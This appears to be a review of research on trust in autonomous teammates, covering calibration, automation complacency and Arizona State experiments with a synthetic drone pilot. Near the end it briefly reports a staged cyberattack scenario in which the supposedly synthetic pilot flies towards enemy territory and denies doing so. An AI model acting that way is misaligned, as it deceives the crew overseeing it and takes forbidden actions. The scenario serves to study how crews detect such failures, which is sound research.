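# Trust in autonomous teammates that fail in novel conditions

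## How people come to depend on an autonomous teammate

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one autonomous agent who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. For example, the agent might fly a drone while two people plan the route and take the photographs. Research on such teams belongs mainly to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and it addresses a problem that engineers met decades ago in process plants and cockpits. People come to depend on a machine that works well nearly all of the time, but they learn to do so in ordinary conditions, where they see little evidence of how it will behave in other conditions.

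A novel condition is one that the agent was not built, trained or tested for, or one that its human partners have not seen it handle. For example, an agent may cope well with a crosswind that its designers tested, but a crew that has flown with it only in still air would not know that.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust later studies of drone teams quote word for word, opens with two accidents caused by too much reliance. In the first, pilots trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. In the second, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the review's third case, by contrast, paper mill operators rejected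 automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act, or following its advice, instead of checking or taking over. Earlier writers had also used "trust" to mean a belief, an intention or an action, which made their findings hard to compare. To separate these meanings, Lee and See used a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow.

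An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who rate their own skill highly and the machine's poorly also tend to keep manual control. In one study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Trust scores from a questionnaire therefore aren't enough to predict what somebody will do when conditions turn bad, and a person who leaves the agent running may be doing so because they are busy rather than because they trust it.

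Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an agent and what the agent can do in the current conditions. Lee and See add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the agent's capability changes. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the agent or a particular moment. Trust with high temporal specificity changes with the situation, while trust with low temporal specificity follows only the agent's long-run average performance. Novel conditions test temporal specificity in particular, because a person can have an accurate view of how the agent performs over a year and still be badly wrong about how it will perform on a given day.

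Overreliance means depending on the agent where it does worse than the alternative, and underreliance means failing to use it where it does better. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. An agent that gets six cases in ten right is worth using if the person would get only five right, so a mistake made by following its advice is not by itself a sign of overreliance.

Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: performance, which is what the automation does and has done; process, which is how it works; and purpose, which is why somebody built it. A long run of routine success tells people a great deal about performance but very little about process or purpose. In a novel condition, though, people need to know about process and purpose to judge whether the machine's method still fits the situation and whether its designer intended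 it to be used there. Lee and See note that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust built on rules about normal operation can collapse when the situation stops being normal.

### Tools, supervised systems and teammates

With a tool, a person makes the decisions and directs each use. A supervised automatic system runs by itself while a person watches it. Barshi describes the change from using a tool to supervising a system as a move from being "in the loop", where the person controls the machine directly, to being "on the loop", where the person oversees it and must be ready to intervene if the automation fails.

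Researchers often grade this step on a scale. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reprints a widely used version with ten levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

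A synthetic teammate is a software agent that fills a distinct role in a team and makes its own decisions in that role. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this peer-like arrangement with supervisory control. Its example is a synthetic pilot that needs route information from a human navigator and has to agree on altitude and airspeed with a human photographer. The ladder does not capture this kind of teamwork very well, because it grades how much of a decision the machine takes over and leaves out who needs what from whom. A supervisor can, at least in principle, look at the same instruments that feed the machine, but a navigator has a separate job and depends on the pilot for information that the navigator's own screen may not show.

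Authors use the word "teammate" loosely. In the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, 41 participants each worked with four simulated drones that found soldiers on the ground. The drones either left the classifying to the person, suggested an answer, filled one in for approval, or marked the target and left the person free to change it. The researchers left out automation levels eight and above because they expected people to keep supervising such drones for the foreseeable future. By the definition above, the drones are closer to a supervised system with four parts than to a teammate.

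Whether a partner is labelled a machine or a person may still change how people behave. Lee and See describe an experiment in a simulated pasteurization plant where participants could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, although the same controller ran the pump both times. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when participants thought their partner was a machine, perhaps because they felt that final responsibility then stayed with them. But trust fell quickly in both versions when the partner's performance declined.

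### How routine success wears supervision down

The classic account of how people come to depend on automation is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants by a psychologist. Bainbridge starts from the point that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Her argument and later experiments together give a fairly clear sequence for how dependence develops.

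Dependence begins with use, because people have to rely on most automation before they can see how it behaves, particularly when it carries out actions rather than only displaying information. Lee and See describe a loop in which relying on a machine lets people watch it succeed, success raises their trust, and people check highly trusted automation less often. Trust can then keep rising despite occasional faults. The loop also runs in reverse, since people who distrust a machine and never switch it on have no chance to form a better opinion of it.

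The operator's attention then lapses. According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working. A good automatic controller can also hide the early signs of trouble, correcting for a developing fault so well that the readings look normal until it is too late to save the process.

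In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. They caught fewer when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable, and researchers found the same when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults. Similarly, the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who took up tasks other than driving were less aware of the situation than in manual driving. For partly automated cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload and on glances away from the road as mixed.

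The data don't support blaming this dependence on careless people. In one experiment with automation of constant reliability, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

A person who has stopped paying attention also loses situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is currently happening that matters to the task. Bainbridge points out that operators who run a process by hand keep predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, rather than raw readings. These take time to build up, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act within seconds doesn't have that time and has to decide with very little information.

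Physical skills gradually deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they often use. This is serious because a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, and the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

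Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Simulators can provide only part of this training, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies and giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift. A later experiment gives some support to the second recommendation. Participants in a flight simulation who monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes, then handed the task back to the automation, went on to detect substantially more automation failures than those who had left it running throughout.

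More than thirty years after Bainbridge, *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) named the pattern the automation conundrum. As designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators lose situation awareness and become less likely to be able to take over when needed. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that Endsley expects the conundrum to undermine safety as long as a system needs human oversight and intervention to succeed. Most agents deployed so far meet that condition, because they occasionally need a person to intervene.

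Neville Moray, whose view Lee and See report, held that reduced monitoring is not necessarily a failing, because operators may be weighing the time and attention that monitoring takes against the chance that something is wrong. Constantly watching a machine that fails once in ten thousand hours wastes a trained person's time, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. But this judgment depends on how often operators think the machine fails, which they estimate from the conditions they have seen. Their estimate will be too low for conditions where the machine does worse, and they cannot tell this from the routine record. Even when the machine fails openly, operators do not always stop relying on it. MITRE (2021), in a review of research on complacency, reports that pilots kept using the automation throughout the period in which it was failing.

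### Whether more automation makes failure worse

If routine success has these effects, giving the machine more of the work should help in normal operation and hurt when the machine fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments. It ranked the systems in 18 experiments by degree of automation. The degree is higher when the machine takes part in later stages of a task, such as choosing an action rather than only presenting information, or when it does more of the work within a stage.

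Slides hosted by NASA give a cockpit example. To help a pilot understand what is going on, a display may show all nearby aircraft or only the one most likely to be a threat. To help the pilot decide what to do, the system may offer possible manoeuvres or order a climb. In both cases the second option leaves the pilot less to work out, and the order to climb leaves the least.

Onnasch and colleagues found a pattern that fits Bainbridge's account. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. In the slides, this pattern appears under the heading "The Higher Tree", because a taller tree falls harder. According to the slides, transparency can reduce the problem where it helps people keep track of the situation.

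The human factors researcher David Kaber had complained that individual experiments on levels of automation show inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning took this doubt further in a comment on his critique. They accept that the criteria for choosing the meta-analysis's 18 studies were reasonable, but they distrust using laboratory data to make predictions about people in a complex workplace. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that the behaviour of complex systems is emergent and essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles inductively from studies of complex work itself. If they are right, a trade-off found on a simplified laboratory task could be weak or absent in a working control room.

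In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model, which he had helped to create. He argued that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. This is a fairly modest claim, and it doesn't address the deeper worry about complex systems. Endsley, somewhere in the middle, held that grading automation by level is useful but that designers also need a model that covers more of their choices.

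The meta-analysis is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is for a particular crew and machine, and Jamieson and Skraaning are right to object to reading it that way. Lost practice is still a concern whatever the average across the 18 experiments, because an operator who has not controlled the process by hand for five years is out of practice.

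### Carrying a routine record into new conditions

A small calculation shows how a good record can mislead. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a crew has watched an agent succeed 200 times in routine conditions without a single failure, and suppose that before the first flight they regarded every possible success rate, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it leads to a simple rule:

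expected success rate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After 200 successes, the crew should expect the agent to succeed with probability 201/202, or about 99.5%. If the agent then fails in a novel condition and the crew uses one estimate for all conditions, that estimate falls by about half a percentage point, to 201/203, or about 99.0%. It would take 22 such failures in a row to bring the estimate below 90%.

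Suppose instead that the crew keeps a second record for novel conditions. It starts empty, so the expected success rate is 1/2, and the same single failure lowers it to 1/3. Starting from an empty record, the agent would need 18 straight successes in novel conditions to reach an expected rate of 95%, however long its routine record was.

Keeping a second account for novel conditions matters most, but starting it at 1/2 discards information, because success in routine work is usually some evidence of performance in nearby conditions. A crew might reasonably start the second account at 80% and give that estimate the weight of ten cases. One failure would then lower it to 8/11, or about 73%, which is still far below 99%.

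People can sometimes judge the reliability of different systems separately. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Conditions are harder to tell apart than controllers, because a person has to notice that the present case is one in which the machine's reliability differs. Training can help. One study found that air traffic controllers' trust became more appropriate when training covered how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation. People also continue to rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand, which makes sense when they can work around it.

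The pooled account illustrates a mistake and doesn't model how people feel. It gives every case equal weight, which people often don't do. A machine's worst behaviour tends to affect their trust the most, and a small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built their model around this possibility. They collected trust ratings from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors, and let trust respond by one rule when the system did well and by another when it did badly. Simpler linear models use the same rule for both, so they cannot represent trust that people lose quickly and gain slowly.

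A crew like that might lose most of its trust after the single failure. If the crew still has only one account, this seemingly cautious response produces the opposite error, because the crew will now stop using it in the routine conditions where the agent had succeeded 200 times. In work that Lee and See summarise, a fault affected trust most strongly at first, and the effect then faded exponentially. An equation of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Trust therefore has inertia, and when conditions change faster than it can follow, a person may still distrust the agent after the trouble has passed, or trust it well into the next bad spell.

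### What good switching is worth

A second invented example can help estimate how much a team would gain from getting this right. An agent succeeds in 98% of routine cases and 60% of novel ones, while the person working with it succeeds in 85% of both. Five percent of cases are novel.

| Who handles the cases | Routine cases | Novel cases | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the person | 85% | 85% | 85% |
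| Always the agent | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
| Agent in routine, person in novel | 98% | 85% | 97.35% |
| The same, but the person is out of practice | 98% | 70% | 96.6% |

Always relying on the agent gives a success rate of 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%. Switching perfectly gives 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 85%, or 97.35%. Overreliance can feel sensible from day to day because the difference is only 1.25 percentage points, and a person who never takes over does far better than one who does everything. Over 10,000 cases, though, perfect switching cuts failures from 390 to 265. The entire reduction comes from the 500 novel cases, where failures drop from 200 to 75. If mistakes in novel conditions are also more serious, the average success rate leaves out most of the benefit of switching.

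Taking over in every novel case and no routine ones is a lot to ask of people. Taking over in a novel case raises the success rate by 25 points, while taking over needlessly in a routine case lowers it by 13. Because routine cases are nineteen times as common, someone who catches every novel case but also takes over in about one routine case in ten does no better overall than someone who leaves the agent alone. Telling people to trust the agent less is therefore a crude remedy, and experiments with decision aids need to measure both missed and needless takeovers.

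The calculation also leaves out the effort of paying attention, which was Moray's point, and it treats the person's 85% success rate as fixed, though Bainbridge gives good reason to think it isn't. In the last row of the table, the person has let the agent do nearly everything for some time and now succeeds in only 70% of novel cases. Perfect switching then yields 96.6%, half a percentage point better than never switching. If the person's success rate in novel cases falls to 60%, taking over gains nothing, even if the person recognises every novel case immediately.

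## A synthetic drone pilot that did not anticipate its crew's needs

A drone crew's navigator has no flight controls, so a navigator who loses confidence in the pilot can't take over, as people could in the earlier examples. The navigator still needs the pilot to reach the next target, so the crew depends on its pilot from the first minute, before anyone has seen how the pilot behaves. Researchers at Arizona State University studied this dependence with a simulated drone, which a software agent flew in one experiment. Crews with the software pilot scored about as well overall as crews of novices, but they handled individual targets less efficiently.

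### The drone task

A crew of three flies the drone over ground targets and photographs as many as it can in a mission of up to 40 minutes. The navigator plans the route and passes on any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. The task imitates the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator drone (Myers, 2016, *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*). Each crew member has two screens, which show the drone's heading, speed and altitude along with information that only that role can see. The crew communicates by text chat.

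To get a good photograph, the crew must share information, negotiate and give feedback, in that order. For example, the navigator tells the pilot that the next waypoint is a target, that airspeed must stay between 50 and 200, and how close the drone must come. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude above 3,000 feet so that the camera settings will work. Once the photographer has a good picture, he or she tells the other two that the drone can move on.

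Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, the final report on the project, turned the timing of this sequence into a score:

coordination score = (time from information to feedback) / (time from negotiation to feedback)

If the information arrives at minute 10, the negotiation happens at minute 12 and the feedback follows at minute 13, the score is 3/1, or 3. If the crew negotiates at minute 10 and the navigator's information arrives at minute 12, with feedback still at minute 13, the score is 1/3. A score below 1 therefore means that the crew did things in the wrong order. Scores further above 1 are not necessarily better.

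Timing is harder in chat than in speech. An earlier study compared ten crews who talked over an intercom with ten who typed. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, but crews with shorter delays scored higher. A crew member who has to ask for information waits through at least two of these delays, one for the question and one for the answer, which add up to about 21 seconds plus typing time. The crew avoids this wait when a teammate sends the information unprompted.

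### How the synthetic pilot worked

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot in ACT-R, a software framework that simulates human thought and how long people take to remember a fact or move a mouse. The laboratory wanted a training partner with human weaknesses. Myers argues that people who train with a flawless partner will expect perfection in the field, where their human teammates will be slow and forgetful. The work took more than a decade and cost millions of dollars.

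To choose a waypoint, the synthetic pilot had to step forwards or backwards through an alphabetical list of 109 names. It worked out which way to step by recalling chunks of the alphabet. Its builders had taken these chunks from a psychological model based partly on the phrasing of the children's alphabet song. According to Cooke and colleagues, the finished agent had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

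The synthetic pilot had five components, which analysed language, tracked the situation, operated the flight controls, managed the dialogue and composed messages. Nearly all of this work passed through one bottleneck, so the pilot could not read a message and adjust the controls at the same time.

*Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009), an early design report, describes how the pilot handled each part of the flight in three steps. It checked whether a setting, such as the next waypoint, was right. If not, it obtained the correct value from memory, its screen or a teammate, and then changed the setting. This was a sensible way to fly, but it led the pilot to ask for information it lacked without similarly leading it to work out what the photographer lacked. The dialogue component could send information as well as request it, and it followed conversational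 rules such as answering questions, but answering still required a teammate to ask first.

The pilot understood only a limited range of English, so the researchers gave crews written templates for their messages. A template named the waypoint, gave its type and spelled out each restriction in a full sentence. The instructions warned against misspelling a waypoint's name and against shorthand such as "A>3000", because A might mean altitude or airspeed. They also advised the navigator to put everything into one message. If the photographer's request for more altitude arrived between two messages from the navigator, the pilot might apply it to the wrong waypoint. The pilot replied by choosing a stored message and filling in one or two blanks.

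Judging by its test scores, the synthetic pilot was ready to join a crew. In 120 test runs with simple software agents as crewmates, it averaged 889 out of 1,000, compared with about 767 for human pilots.

### Crews who believed that their pilot was synthetic

Before the agent was ready, the researchers tested whether people would behave differently just because they believed their pilot was a machine. They told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was synthetic, and in ten other crews that the pilot was a person at another site. In both groups, the pilot was an ordinary participant in a separate room. An experiment like this, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, is called a Wizard of Oz study.

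The crews scored almost the same, averaging 256 with the supposedly synthetic pilot and 259 with the human one. People who believed their pilot was synthetic liked it more, were more eager to work with it again, and reported less workload by the last mission. That they liked it more although it flew no better is a slight reason to worry that people's trust in a machine partner may not match its performance, but the study asked about liking rather than trust.

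The "synthetic" crews also made more suggestions, 696 against 511. Cooke and colleagues interpreted this as a wish to control the automation, but the evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant across missions (p = .45). Cooke and Myers (2013) had reported in an early account, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, that crews ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. In the final counts, these crews sent slightly more messages per mission than the others, 109 against 102, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring it, though their messages could still have been short.

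A larger problem is that many participants may not have believed the deception. When the researchers asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" group said they had suspected the pilot was human. The question was leading, and some people probably changed their minds only on hearing it, so nobody knows how many believed the story during the missions. If most did not, the study would understate the effect of the label.

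Across all twenty crews, people sent more updates on their own status without being asked as they gained experience, and they tended to ask fewer questions about everyone else's. Human factors researchers call it "pushing" information when someone sends it before a teammate asks, and "pulling" when someone has to ask for it. Crews with human pilots moved from pulling towards pushing as they learned what the others needed, whatever the researchers had told them about the pilot.

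### Novice, expert and synthetic pilots compared

In the next experiment, the real agent was the pilot. Ten crews flew with it, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for sending and requesting information at each target. The navigators and photographers were ordinary participants in all thirty crews, and each crew flew five missions.

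| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own performance (out of 1,000) | 608 | 764 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

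Team performance was slightly higher with the synthetic pilot than with a novice, but the difference was not significant (p = .178). Crews with an expert did clearly better than both. At individual targets, crews with the synthetic pilot did significantly worse than those with a novice. The efficiency score for each target starts at 1,000 and loses one point for each second near the target and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. A gap of 46 points equals 46 more seconds per target, or about one more bad or missed photograph in every four or five targets.

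Some of Myers's figures may explain how crews could be worse at targets and still match the novices overall. Navigators who worked with the synthetic pilot lost about 1 point on average for time in an alarm state, while those with a novice pilot lost 78. But those with the synthetic pilot lost more points for missing important waypoints, 904 against 682, though this difference was just short of significance. The synthetic crews seem to have kept the drone out of trouble while getting less done, and a combined score can hide that trade-off.

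The synthetic pilot's own score was 608 with human crewmates, far below the 889 it earned with software crewmates. Its scores also varied about three times as much as those of the novice pilots. Its partners in the 120 test runs had been simple programs, so working with people was a novel condition. Anyone who had based their trust on those runs would have badly overestimated how well the pilot would perform with a human crew.

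The favourable comparison with novices also leaves out the software's breakdowns. In four of the fifty missions, it stopped interacting with its crew, even when the crew wrote to it clearly and on time. These missions had no valid team scores, so the researchers used multiple imputation to estimate them from the remaining data. That is a reasonable way to study how the agent coordinates when it is working, but the breakdowns would matter a lot to a crew deciding whether to depend on it.

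Myers concludes that a synthetic teammate can replace a human one without making training less effective, since navigators and photographers scored about the same with the agent as with a novice human pilot. This goes further than the data, because a non-significant difference between groups of ten crews doesn't show that the groups are equal, and nobody tested whether people who had trained with the agent later worked well with a human pilot.

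The missions also contained unexpected events, which the researchers called roadblocks, such as a new target that appeared partway through. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for crews with an expert pilot as for novice crews, and about seven times as high as for synthetic crews. If synthetic crews overcame half of their roadblocks, for instance, expert crews would overcome about 88%. Synthetic crews did somewhat worse than novice crews, but the difference was not significant. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, an analysis of the same three kinds of crew, found that synthetic crews reorganised their communication and their handling of the drone less than expert crews did when conditions changed. Novice crews adjusted the controls and the vehicle more, but didn't reorganise their communication much either.

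### Why the crew became passive

The researchers concluded that the agent could communicate and identify what it needed for its own job, but could not identify in time what its teammates needed, particularly in novel conditions. Suppose the navigator adds a target mid-mission. A pilot that seeks only the information it needs itself will ask for the speed limit and the radius, then fly there. The photographer also needs to know that the order of targets has changed and how high the drone will be, and may find out only after preparing the camera for a different target. On a familiar route, the photographer can guess these things from the last few targets, so the pilot's failure to share them does less harm.

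Cooke and colleagues predicted before the experiment that the agent would fly better than it worked with others, and that it would send and request information at the wrong times. This makes their diagnosis more convincing than if they had come up with it after seeing the results.

One measure of anticipation is the anticipation ratio, the number of pushes (information sent unprompted) divided by the number of pulls (requests for information) in a team's messages. A crew with 30 pushes and 20 pulls has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that people more often receive information before asking for it than after. But a nearly silent crew with three pushes and two pulls also scores 1.5, and a push that arrives too late counts as much as one that arrives in time. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) later examined how anticipatory pushing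 relates to trust in the same drone task.

The researchers summarised the synthetic crews as pulling more information than they pushed, but their published counts support only part of this. The synthetic crews did send the fewest status updates and repeat their requests the most. However, they asked far fewer questions about their teammates' status than the other crews. In the first mission they averaged 5.5 of these questions, compared with 14.2 for novice crews and 17.9 for expert crews. Novice and expert crews asked fewer as they gained experience, while the synthetic crews stayed at about the same level.

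Dividing status updates by the average number of inquiries in the first and last missions gives a rough ratio of 2.6 for synthetic crews, 1.8 for novice crews and 1.7 for expert crews. The synthetic crews have the highest ratio, the reverse of what one would expect from the summary. The calculation uses only two of the eight kinds of message the researchers counted, so it is not a proper anticipation ratio for the whole conversation. It does suggest that the synthetic crews' problem was too few status updates and too few inquiries, which fits the researchers' other description of them as passive.

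They attribute the spread of this passivity to entrainment, in which one member's behaviour gradually changes how the rest of the team communicates. The pilot is well placed to have this effect because the navigator and photographer must both work with it to get a photograph. If it rarely volunteers information, the others have little to respond to and may settle into supplying what it requests. The expert pilots seem to have had the opposite influence. Their navigators and photographers had no special skill, yet only the expert crews improved significantly in team performance over the missions.

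Some of the passivity might have causes other than entrainment. The count of a crew's messages includes the pilot's own, so a quiet pilot lowers the total even if nobody else changes. The templates probably contributed too, because a navigator who has learned to put everything into one message has less reason to send casual updates. Counting only the humans' messages, among crews who all used the same templates, would test entrainment better.

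### Between rigid and unstable coordination

The researchers also argued that teams do best when their coordination is neither too rigid nor too unstable, a state they call metastable. They measured it with recurrence analysis, which looks for repeated patterns in a sequence of events.

They divided a mission into minutes and noted who sent a message in each one. Two minutes match if the same people wrote and the same people stayed silent in both, and a recurrence plot marks every matching pair with a dot. If minute 5 matches minute 20, minute 6 matches minute 21 and minute 7 matches minute 22, the three dots form a diagonal line, because a stretch of the conversation has repeated itself. Determinism is the share of dots that lie on such lines:

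determinism = dots on diagonal lines / all dots

A plot with 500 dots, of which 260 lie on diagonal lines, has a determinism of 52%. High determinism means that a crew's pattern of writing is predictable, but not that the crew is well organised, because several minutes of complete silence also count as a repeated pattern. In the published example for a synthetic crew, some of the determinism came from a period when all three members were silent.

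The example plots from the experiment with three kinds of pilot show 52% for a synthetic crew, 34% for a novice crew and 47% for an expert crew. This order matches the theory. Still, each number comes from a single crew in a single mission, and the synthetic crew, which is supposedly rigid, is only five percentage points above the expert crew, which the theory treats as ideal.

The plots from the Wizard of Oz study fit less well. They show 46% for a crew who thought their pilot was human and 77.6% for one who thought it was synthetic, and the researchers present both crews as high-performing. If 52% is rigid enough to harm a crew, the one with 77.6% should have struggled. The project report analysed the order of senders and receivers rather than who wrote in each minute, and found no significant difference in determinism between the two groups (p = .230), although the researchers later reported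 more stable coordination in the "synthetic" group. In a third experiment, where failures were deliberately injected, the gap between the examples was again small, with 48% for a strong crew and 54% for a weak one.

The researchers base their claim on all the crews, and the plots only illustrate it. But even across all thirty crews in the three-pilot experiment, the moderate pattern appeared in those with an expert pilot, whose skill and script could have produced both the pattern and the good results. Evidence that moderate determinism itself helps would have to show that, among crews with the same kind of pilot, those with middling determinism do best. A team plausibly needs some routine and some freedom to depart from it, but there is much less support for treating a figure near 47% as a target.

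### What a machine team player would need

Years before these experiments, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set out what people need from a machine teammate. They started from how people cooperate. Partners enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and warn each other before dropping out.

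To meet their ten challenges, an agent must keep to this compact, model what its partners are trying to do, be predictable, accept direction, make its status and intentions obvious, interpret its partners' signals, negotiate goals, plan with others, help direct attention to what matters, and keep the effort of coordination down. An earlier chapter, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), put two of these requirements first: people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it.

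The drone pilot only partly met the demand for predictability. Its stock messages and regular habits made it easy enough to predict, but Klein and colleagues ask for predictability in both directions, so the pilot should also have been able to predict that the photographer would soon need an altitude. They also caution designers that an agent that adapts more to its partners may become harder for them to predict.

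The templates let the crew direct the pilot's flying with requests such as to climb, slow down or go back for a missed photograph, and these cover most of what a routine mission requires. But the crew could not use them to change how the pilot worked with the crew, for example by asking it to announce every change of route from then on. Such an instruction would have addressed the weakness the researchers diagnosed.

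The pilot did worst at signalling its state. When it broke down, it stopped responding, and its crewmates had to work out whether it was busy, confused or no longer functioning. Klein and colleagues give an aviation example of the hidden trouble Bainbridge described in process plants: an autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing until it no longer can, then hands over the aircraft. The usual remedy, a fixed alarm, tends to go off too early or too late. The agent needs to report that it is approaching its limits while the crew still has time to prepare.

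But every message takes time to write and read, which is why the list includes limiting the effort of coordination. A pilot that reported each small change in speed would have an excellent anticipation ratio and be a nuisance. Klein and colleagues also wanted agents to fit people's needs, but the message templates made people adapt to the agent.

Klein and colleagues argued for the ten challenges from experience and earlier research, and the drone experiments did not test each challenge separately. The expert pilots differed from the synthetic one in skill, language and script all at once. Still, Klein and colleagues expected that early machine teammates might take language literally and anticipate poorly, like a novice or a young child, and this fairly describes the synthetic pilot that appeared twelve years later.

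### Which limits belong to this agent

Several of the pilot's weaknesses came from its design. A pilot based on a modern language model would cope with most abbreviations and misspellings, so its crew could write to it normally, and it would not have to choose its replies from stored sentences. It could also keep reading messages while flying if its designers ran the two jobs in parallel.

The poor anticipation is harder to attribute to old technology. The novice human pilots had an ordinary command of English and no trouble with shorthand, but the researchers rated teamwork in their crews no higher than in the synthetic ones, and their crews did not overcome significantly more roadblocks. Fluent language was therefore not enough to improve a crew's results. The expert pilots also knew the task and had a script for what to send and request at each target, and either advantage could explain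 why they did better.

A language model may have learned a good deal about teamwork in training, and its designers could also give it the experts' script. It would still need to track its teammates' work, including things that appear only on their screens, to use the script at the right moment. If it acts only when someone writes to it, it will be as passive as the ACT-R pilot. To test this directly, researchers could replace the ACT-R pilot with a language model, add targets without warning, and count how often the photographer learns of the change before having to ask.

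## Drone crews facing the pilot's failures, and two ways to train them

The software pilot had broken down in only four of its fifty missions, so the Arizona State researchers had few chances to see how a crew copes with a failing pilot. In their third experiment, they caused the failures themselves. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary like the software's, and the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was synthetic. This let them give every crew the same fault at the same target, which would have been hard to do with real software.

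### Ten missions with deliberate failures

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, in which 22 crews each flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021) gives the schedule of failures. The first mission had none. Each of the other nine had one automation failure (a fault in equipment such as a display) and one autonomy failure (a fault in the pilot's understanding or actions). The last ten minutes of the final mission also included a simulated cyberattack, in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so.

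To overcome a failure, a crew had to deal with it within a time limit and, for most failures, also get a good photograph of the target. Crews overcame about 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures. Only nine of the 22 crews (41%) overcame the cyberattack.

The last figure is rough, because each crew faced the attack only once. With nine successes in 22 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 61%. The attack also came at the end of a long day, in a mission with more targets than the others, so tiredness and workload may have caused some of the misses.

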